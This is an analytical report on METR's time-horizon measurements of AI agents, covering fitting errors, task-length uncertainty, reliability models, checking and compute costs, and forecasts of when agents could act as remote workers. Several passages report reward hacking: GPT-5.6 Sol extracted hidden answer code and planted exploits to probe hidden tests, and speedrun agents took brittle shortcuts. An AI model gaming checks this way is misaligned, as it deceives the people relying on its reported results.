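No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and the best models of 2026 complete most of the set, which leaves few failures for estimating their 50% horizons. Running a model several times on each task adds less information than the standard fit assumes, because it treats the runs as independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if they were, all the runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. Estimates for the leading models therefore depend mostly on the few long tasks that separate them. David Rein of METR wrote of the result for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

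The error that METR corrected in March 2026 affected these models most. When METR's software fitted a horizon and slope to each agent's results, it mistakenly applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. This made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon, because it declines more slowly as tasks get longer, and lowers a weak model's. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14 and a half hours to 12, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 320 minutes to 293. Because the mistake raised the newest points and lowered the oldest, the doubling times that METR published in January are probably a little too short.

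In a research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry looked for other sources of error, using Claude Opus 4.6 as his main example because it was nearest the edge of the task set. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When Barry changed every run on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Among the reasonable alternative curves he tried, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit had the same slope for every model.

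A few tasks can also change a horizon substantially. Instructions and solutions for 34 of the tasks are public, and when Barry left those tasks out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop equal to about three months of progress at the recent pace. Other models' 50% horizons generally moved by 5 to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Opus 4.6 could have seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also does well on similar optimisation work elsewhere. Barry concluded that the result mainly illustrates how sensitive horizons are to a few tasks.

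The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. Barry compared several people's times on the same task, and researchers' estimates with later timings. He found that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Researchers are especially likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest ratings, so an agent that completes a "24-hour" task may have done only eight hours of work. When Barry lowered every rating above eight hours to eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%. He also added random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to lengths with no error. This suggested a reduction of around 30%, though he couldn't rule out anything from none to 60%.

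Most of his variations lowered recent 50% horizons, so the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more likely too high than too low. Few moved the result outside METR's interval, mainly because the interval is so wide.

Cheating produced a larger discrepancy than any of these choices. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. Neither is quite right, because a run in which the model exploits the scoring program doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. METR did not consider the figures robust.

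The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. Taken literally, the lowest would mean that the horizon had stopped growing after Claude Opus 4.6, and the middle one would mean that it had doubled every six or seven weeks since. Both larger figures exceed the length of every task in TH1.1, so they come from extending a curve beyond the tasks METR tested. A trend line that includes this model could therefore show almost any recent rate of growth.

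### What TH2 adds

METR made TH2 to address the shortage of hard tasks, and TH2 again includes a range of tasks that the leading models fail. Some of the new tasks depend on judgement, which models are worse at than coding.

The new range relies on weaker data about how long tasks take people. The lengths of the longest added tasks are estimated rather than timed, according to Newsroom America, as were most of the longest in TH1.1. Barry's analysis shows that estimates are noisier than timings and that this noise inflates the highest horizons.

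Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) on TH2. This falls between METR's earlier estimates on TH1.1, which were 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The agreement is useful evidence because TH2 extends to task lengths where TH1.1 gave little information. If the trend had come only from saturation of the old tasks, it would probably have changed at those lengths. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because the same organisation built both sets and both rely on estimated lengths for the longest tasks.

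### Whether every doubling is an equal step

METR's chart gives an increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 the same height as an increase from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked in October 2026 whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI. Their main model uses item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions. It gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. The model lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes a human, whereas METR assumes a straight line.

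The reanalysis split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted its model to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Its model predicted the results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 scores. The improvement was mostly for AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The competing curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the reanalysis barely changes the figures for 2026.

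The nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes explains the difference. An AI that can do the shorter tasks in that range needs only slightly more ability to do the longer ones, so raising the horizon from three to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

The model abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly once both were on the same scale, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line fit averages over the whole task set, so for models in the flat stretch its result is closer to a general ability score than to a task length. The steps on METR's chart are roughly even as gains in ability on these tasks, but not as gains in the minutes of human work that an AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which appears when they plot their results against time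 even though their model doesn't use release dates.

Forecasts of remote workers need time horizons measured in human time because they depend on when agents will manage projects that take weeks. No data show how difficulty rises between a one-day task and a one-month task. If it rises slowly, a modest improvement in the models could extend horizons from days to weeks, but if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while the models continue to improve. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the straight-line relationship should hold for new, longer tasks, and they warn that the usual checks on a straight-line model would not detect a bend.

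Jonas Moss fitted four models of how the horizon grows over time to the TH1.1 results in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The models predicted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The measurements so far support a doubling time of about four months in recent years, but they can't show whether the underlying curve is a steady exponential.

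### Lewis on the missing scale

Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), arguing that nobody has a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement in an AI, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, people can say that one model is better than another, but not that progress is accelerating or that one release was a bigger improvement than the last. For example, someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but is not 50% better.

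Lewis argues that time horizons do not escape the problem, even though minutes are real units with a true zero, because the minutes measure the tasks and not the AI. He observes that each doubling of the horizon goes with a rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, so steady gains in an ordinary test score appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

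He attributes the exponential growth in time horizons largely to how human completion times behave. In his account, the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task becomes harder for them, and a less able person takes some constant multiple of the time a more able one takes. A child working out a multiplication might need many times as long as an adult who remembers the answer, but that doesn't mean the adult is many times better at maths in general. The AI's own improvement could therefore be roughly linear.

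Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5's corrected horizon is 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's is 719. The 426-minute gain is larger than Claude Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so it would count as a greater advance than all earlier progress in computing. Multiplying the horizon by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change this result. Avoiding it requires a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one.

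Lewis also questions the 2024 speed-up. METR's single-step tasks and the longer HCAST tasks are in effect two benchmarks joined end to end. A longer task requires many steps to go right in succession, so small differences in reliability have large effects. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts, and one at 98% does so in 67%, though their single-step scores differ by only three points. Models moved from the first group of tasks to the second around when the trend steepened, so a constant rate of improvement could have looked like an acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, also shows a speed-up in 2024. Lewis suspects the same effect there, because benchmark designers were then adding many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning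 that separate reasoning models from one another especially well.

He concedes that the evidence on ECI is far from conclusive. If he is right about METR's tasks, the slower growth before 2024 is weaker evidence about the current pace than it seems, because it came from a different kind of test. That would be a reason to prefer the recent doubling times when extrapolating to longer tasks, provided those tasks behave like the ones METR already has.

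Lewis's argument weakens the forecast less than it weakens most popular uses of the chart. To predict when agents will complete month-long tasks, a forecaster needs the horizon to keep doubling at its present rate until it reaches a month, but doesn't need to know how much more capable those agents will be in some deeper sense. The argument does remove one reason to expect the trend to continue, because without a proper scale there is no law of steady improvement that would produce the straight line. The line is a pattern observed on two or three related sets of tasks.

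### The pace and the levels

In a November 2026 robustness check on LessWrong, different choices of analysis changed doubling times by less than 10%, but could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of about two. This is largely because an error that scales every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Even an error in only the newest model's horizon has a limited effect when the trend line covers many doublings. For example, the horizon doubled about every 2.9 months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, and if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were only six hours, the doubling time would be 3.4 months.

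Early in 2026, time horizons calculated from WeirdML, a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's. Their doubling time was about five months, close to METR's. The choice of tasks affected the apparent length of work that an agent can do far more than the apparent rate of improvement.

The 10% covers only the choices of analysis. Changing the task set shortened METR's doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened it by a third. Three to five months is a reasonable summary of the recent doubling time, and six and a half months describes the whole period since 2019. None of the measurements shows a slowdown, but the newest models are so close to the limits of the tests that a recent slowdown could easily have gone undetected.

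The time horizons themselves support much weaker claims. In one set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of those that take people somewhere between several hours and a few days, and later models can probably do more. If that starting point is off by a factor of two, a forecast shifts by one doubling time, which is three to five months. METR's lowest and highest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far enough apart to shift a forecast by 14 to 23 months.

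## How reliable and how cheap a remote worker must be

METR's best-known chart shows time horizons at a 50% success rate, which METR uses because it is the easiest to estimate, not because it describes useful work. A manager who assigns a project expects the employee to finish it or report that something has gone wrong. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and METR's pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether the agent gave any warning.

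### The cost of checking

An agent that succeeds on half its attempts can still save a lot of work if the results are easy to check. Suppose a task takes a skilled person 16 hours, and checking each of the agent's attempts takes two hours. If a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, the agent needs two attempts on average to succeed, so a person spends four hours checking instead of 16 hours doing the task, which saves 12 hours.

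In practice, the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 16-hour tasks divide as METR found with GPT-5: the agent always completes a third of them, never completes another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. After one failure, there is a two-thirds chance that the task is one the agent can never do, so a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. Checking that attempt takes two hours and saves 2.7 hours on average, so it is barely worthwhile. A third attempt would succeed one time in ten and take more time to check than it saved on average.

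| How the work is done | Human hours per finished 16-hour task |
|---|---|
| A person does it | 16 |
| Independent attempts, 2 hours of checking each | 4 |
| GPT-5's pattern, with a person taking over after two failures | 9.7 |
| Half the tasks always fail, with a person taking over after one failure | 10 |
| Independent attempts, 12 hours of checking each | 24 |

In the last row, checking is nearly as hard as doing the work, so using the agent takes more labour than it saves, even though its success rate is the same as in the second row. If T is the time a person needs for the task, c the time to check an attempt and p the success rate, the agent saves labour only if c is less than p × T. This holds whether the agent makes independent attempts until one succeeds or a person takes over after the first failure. Checking must therefore take less than half as long as doing the task at a 50%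 success rate, and less than four-fifths as long at 80%.

These calculations all assume that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses one failure in ten, about 9% of accepted work will be faulty when the agent succeeds half the time, and 2.4% when it succeeds four times in five. Agents can also make their failures harder to notice by cheating on the tests used to check their work. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

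A 50% horizon is therefore most informative about work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as making a program faster without changing its output. It is much less informative about work like a market analysis or a legal memo, where a checker may have to repeat much of the research.

### Ord's half-life model

METR measures horizons at only two success rates, so anyone who wants to know about 90% or 99% needs a rule for how success declines as tasks get longer. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed the simplest one. In this model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human time that a task contains. Its success rate declines like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

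success rate = 0.5^(t / H₅₀)

Here t is the task's human time and H₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a 16-hour one. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the formula:

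H_p = H₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% reliability, the multiplier on the 50% horizon is 0.322. It is about one-seventh for 90% and one-seventieth for 99%, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Ord also converted these ratios into delays. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If they double every four months, the delays would be about six and a half months and two years.

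Ord, a researcher at Oxford, drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. The curves seemed to fit about as well as METR's own, although they have one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He did not formally compare the fits statistically. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

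### The 80% horizon beside the 50% horizon

The half-life model makes a prediction that is easy to test, because METR publishes both horizons. Ord quotes the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) gives those for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is from a version of METR's chart that the technology writer Ramez Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Barry's research note.

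| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
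| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 5 hours |

The first four rows are TH1 results and the last two are TH1.1. The prediction is too high in every row. It is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model when Ord wrote, and more than three times too high for Claude Opus 4.5.

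In March 2025, METR estimated nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days. But the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon fell from about 0.25 to 0.09 during 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold and the 80% horizon less than twofold. The 80% horizon then rose about ninefold in roughly four months, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Some of this rise may come from the change of task set and from METR's correction of its curves, which had been too flat and had exaggerated the gap between the two horizons.

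From February 2025 to March 2026, the 80% horizon grew about 16-fold, doubling about every three months, and the 50% horizon grew at least as fast, so the gap between them has not clearly narrowed. If Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon had returned to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level, and if it was longer, the ratio was even lower.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. If METR is right, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date later but doesn't change the growth rate. With a four-month doubling time, a fourfold gap between the horizons adds eight months and an elevenfold gap adds about 14.

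### Why the failure rate seems to fall

Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients survive or machine parts last. It adds one number, k, to Ord's model. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, rises during a task if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every agent, so the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

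In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord wrote that this consistency had convinced him. The new curve explains much of the mismatch in the table. It predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322^(1/k) times the 50% horizon. Agents' values of k cluster around 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.15, close to GPT-5's 0.18. The curve doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09, which would require a k of about 0.48, because Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to those for other agents. Ord suspected that the data on any single model were too noisy to explain this discrepancy.

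A falling failure rate means that agents do better on tasks much longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on short ones, than Ord first thought. The table shows both curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon if it falls (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
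| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The bottom row is unreliable. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, with seven language models favouring each, because the two nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, though they diverge widely outside that range. By Ord's calculation, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at a failure rate of about one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and TH1.1 has 228. Many jobs need success rates of 99% or more, and the existing data are almost no help in judging how close agents are to that.

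Hamilton interprets the falling rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. He estimates k at about 0.37 for METR's human testers and suggests that people correct their errors better than agents do. Ord's original analysis had already found that people didn't fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks. Their actual success rate was above 20%.

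But the failure rate can fall without error correction. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, each task can have a constant failure rate while the average across tasks falls, because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures and the tasks still running later are mostly easy ones. GPT-5's uneven record on tasks of similar length makes this explanation plausible. The human figures combine people of different ability, which would have the same effect.

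If agents recover from their own mistakes, it makes sense for an employer to let one keep working. If the falling rate only reflects a mixture of tasks, the employer gains more from learning which tasks the agent can do and assigning it only those. A worker with a narrow but predictable range can be useful even if its average success rate looks poor.

### What an attempt may cost

Time horizons also leave out the price of the agent's work. The checking rule can include it. Let w be a person's hourly wage and a the cost of one attempt by the agent, including its tokens and any other computing. Using the agent is cheaper than using the person if:

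a < w × (p × T − c)

At $150 an hour, a person's work on the 16-hour task costs $2,400. If checking each attempt by an agent takes two hours, the attempt can cost up to $900 at a 50% success rate, or $1,620 at 80%, before using the agent becomes more expensive than having a person do the task. More reliable agents are worth more per attempt, but an agent that spends heavily on computing to raise its success rate may not be cheaper overall.

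OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, half as much as the median researcher's agents at list prices, though OpenAI's own cost of running the agents is presumably lower. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. This shows that agents can be worth a great deal under expert supervision, but it doesn't show that they could replace the supervisors.

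### METR's expenditure horizon

METR recognised that its pass-or-fail tasks don't set comparable budgets for people and agents, and in July 2026 it proposed a measure that does, the expenditure horizon (METR, 2026). This is the amount of money at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement on a problem with a numerical score. The agent is the better purchase only below that amount. The definition relies on a pattern in earlier tests, in which agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

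METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Almost any further gain comes from a genuine improvement to a heavily optimised program.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent 142 hours on a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised its estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' own. From this evidence, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went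 into ideas that failed, but the cost of each 1% was surprisingly stable as the program became faster.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could use 32 processors continuously and spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and experiments. METR re-ran the resulting programs many times, because training times vary and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by chance.

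The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster, a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, a horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought a speedup of about 4%. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept. He praised GPT-5.5's reworking of how the program loads data, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents also tried brittle shortcuts, such as stopping the training as soon as it first reached the target.

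Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, a manager can't get the same gain again by running it a second time. METR explains this with what it calls the apple-picking model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement, so another run finds little once they have made the ones within reach. The same problem limits repeated attempts in the checking example.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the human rate. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. If they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400, which is more than any run spent. The order of the models is more stable, though GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest rate. METR suspects that it has undercounted human effort, which would make the true horizons longer, because its estimate omits the research behind borrowed ideas and much of the time that contributors spent thinking.

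Some conditions of METR's experiment may also have made agents look worse than they are. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to an inefficient set-up, though it doubts that cheaper runs would have found many more improvements. The starting program already included some work by agents, so they may have already found some of the easy improvements. The experiment also left out the newest models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come out by then.

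The result has other limits. METR tested agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with agents, and it has no comparable curve for a person with an agent's help. The measure also works only where a score rises fairly smoothly with effort, and most office work has no such score. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) warned that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs from training one with over 100 billion. If agents eventually match people's returns at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will not exist. METR says that reaching this point across AI research would, by many definitions, mean the field had been automated.

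The agents' modest progress on the speedrun is compatible with long time horizons on METR's other tasks, because passing a fixed threshold once is easier than continuing to find improvements after the obvious ones are gone. A remote worker who completes defined assignments mainly needs to pass such thresholds, but one hired to keep improving a product must also find the less obvious improvements.

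### The reliability and cost behind the forecasts

Aschenbrenner's description of a worker that completes projects independently implies a high success rate. His token table also implies a low cost, because the millions of tokens he equates with several months of work would cost far less than several months' salary. Agents now spend much more on long work than those tokens would cost. The speedrun agents had $10,000 each and achieved gains of 1.5% or less. Most of the money went on experiments, which his table doesn't include.

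AI 2027 came with a more explicit standard in its graph of coding horizons at 80% reliability. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread read the graph's faster-than-exponential curve as reaching four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would match it. None of the models in the table above reached four hours by then. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, a few months later than the curve.

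The curve then becomes much steeper. By November 2026, according to Naam, it had reached tasks that take people months. His comparison of benchmark trends with OpenAI's internal data implies that the company's recent models have an 80% horizon of about nine hours. That figure is a rough extrapolation from their ECI scores, but even if the true horizon were four times as long, it would be less than a working week.

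The scenario also requires agents to succeed more than 80% of the time. If an agent failed one month-long project in five, its employer would still need people who could recognise the failures and take over. Agent-3-mini, which outperforms OpenBrain's typical employee, presumably seldom needs such help. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-3-mini's cost only with Agent-3's, not with a salary.

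## What time horizon would count as a remote worker, and when the trend reaches it

Neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* specified the time horizon that a remote worker would need. The candidates range from one working week to three working years, a 150-fold difference. That is a little over seven doublings, or 29 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Forecasters who agree on the measurements and the pace can therefore disagree by more than two years about when a remote worker will arrive.

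### The proposed thresholds

The lowest reasonable reading of Aschenbrenner's "weeks" is one 40-hour working week. Kwa and colleagues judged that the shortest tasks that count on their own as economically relevant projects take about an hour, and that eight-hour tasks are valuable software projects. An agent with a one-week horizon could therefore do many tasks that companies pay for. Its manager would still have to divide larger projects into weekly assignments and combine the results. Aschenbrenner's worker, by contrast, takes on a big project and comes back when it is finished.

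Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks that take one working month, which they set at 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. A worker on a month-long task has to do most of the planning alone. On METR's scale, the month also includes the time newcomers spend learning how things work, so the task comes closer to testing onboarding than a short one does, although the agent still gets everything it needs to know in the instructions.

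The AI Futures Project uses a much longer threshold for its automated coder. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one. His only stated reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. This is an experienced observer's judgement, and no experiment links either figure to the replacement of engineers.

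Few engineers ever receive an assignment that takes a year, but METR's success-duration curve suggests that a model with a one-year 50% horizon would also be more reliable on shorter tasks than a model with a shorter horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon. On METR's curve, a ratio of four means that the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. The table applies this rule to four horizons.

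| 50% horizon | One-day task | One-week task | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 83% | 50% | 19% | 2% |
| One month (167 hours) | 95% | 81% | 50% | 8% |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 99.6% | 98% | 92% | 50% |
| Four years (8,000 hours) | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 80% |

The last row meets Kokotajlo's requirement of a one-year horizon at 80% reliability. An AI that met it would almost never fail at the month-long and week-long jobs that fill an engineer's year. A company would need that reliability to give up its whole engineering staff, because nobody would be left to fix the failures. A company that hires one remote worker needs less, because colleagues could deal with any failures, so a month at 80% seems a fairer minimum for Aschenbrenner's worker. By the same rule, that implies success on 94% of week-long tasks.

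These percentages are optimistic. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the true ratio could be higher than four. A higher ratio means a flatter curve, with more failures on short tasks. The rule also extends METR's curve far beyond its longest TH1.1 task, which is 30 hours.

### Whether any finite horizon is enough

The AI Futures Project has itself become doubtful about thresholds of this kind. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

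One reason for the doubt is that longer tasks can still leave out the same parts of a job. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. That would still be true at a 10,000-hour horizon. For example, an agent might be able to build any program from a complete specification but unable to find out what a client wants.

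A competent employee can stay in a job for decades, and no project is so long that an employer expects every employee to fail at it. If an AI matched people on tasks of every length, its time horizon measured against theirs would be unlimited. The horizon could reach that point by a particular date only if its doublings took less and less time. Forecasters who expect an AI to match people soon therefore often expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project reports that people disagree strongly about how much faster, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

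But METR's method also gives people a finite horizon, and companies still employ them. Companies also divide long projects into parts, and if an agent leaves good notes for its successor, a year-long project can become 50 week-long ones. An agent that completes 98% of week-long tasks would finish all 50 without a failure only 36% of the time, but a reviewer who catches the one or two failures can have those tasks redone.

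A finite time horizon may be enough for a worker whose projects have natural breaks, such as someone who builds a series of similar websites, but it is less likely to be enough for someone who maintains one complicated system for years. METR's longest tasks are already ones that people can't easily split up. The thresholds are therefore best understood as minimum requirements, and the dates below as the earliest at which software agents would meet them.

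### Arrival dates

The calculations start from Claude Mythos Preview in mid-March 2026, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. They use three doubling times: seven months for the long-run trend, four months as a central estimate of the recent pace, and 89 days for METR's fastest estimate. Reaching a 50% horizon of one working month, 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, would take 3.4 doublings, or 24 months at the slowest pace, 14 at the central pace and 10 at the fastest.

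Dates at a 50% success rate:

| Threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | December 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Three weeks (120 hours) | November 2027 | March 2027 | November 2026 |
| One month (167 hours) | Early 2028 | Spring 2027 | January 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Spring 2030 | Mid-2028 | Late 2027 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | Early 2031 | January 2029 | April 2028 |

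Dates at an 80% success rate:

| Threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | February 2028 | April 2027 | January 2027 |
| Three weeks (120 hours) | January 2029 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| One month (167 hours) | May 2029 | End of 2027 | July 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | June 2031 | March 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | May 2032 | September 2029 | October 2028 |

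Kinniment and colleagues reported a 3.6-month doubling time on TH2, which gives dates between those in the last two columns. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach a month in March 2027, and the 80% horizon would reach a month in October 2027 and a year in November 2028.

A rough cross-check supports the central column. According to Naam, the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the index was growing by 15 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. The check isn't fully independent, because Naam's rule of thumb comes from the same METR horizons.

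The starting values could be wrong in either direction. METR gives 16 hours as a lower bound, and if the true 50% horizon was 32 hours, all the 50% dates come one doubling time earlier. If the 80% horizon was three hours instead of four, all the 80% dates come one to three months later. The starting date matters less. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, so using either date instead of mid-March shifts the results by about three weeks.

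Even at the slowest pace, the trend now reaches a one-month horizon sooner than METR first projected. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected the 50% horizon to pass one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of less than four hours by March 2026, but METR measured at least 16. That lead makes the projected date earlier even if growth has since returned to the long-run pace.

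Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how relying on the slower pace misled her. In January 2026, before she joined METR, she forecast the 50% horizon for the end of that year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

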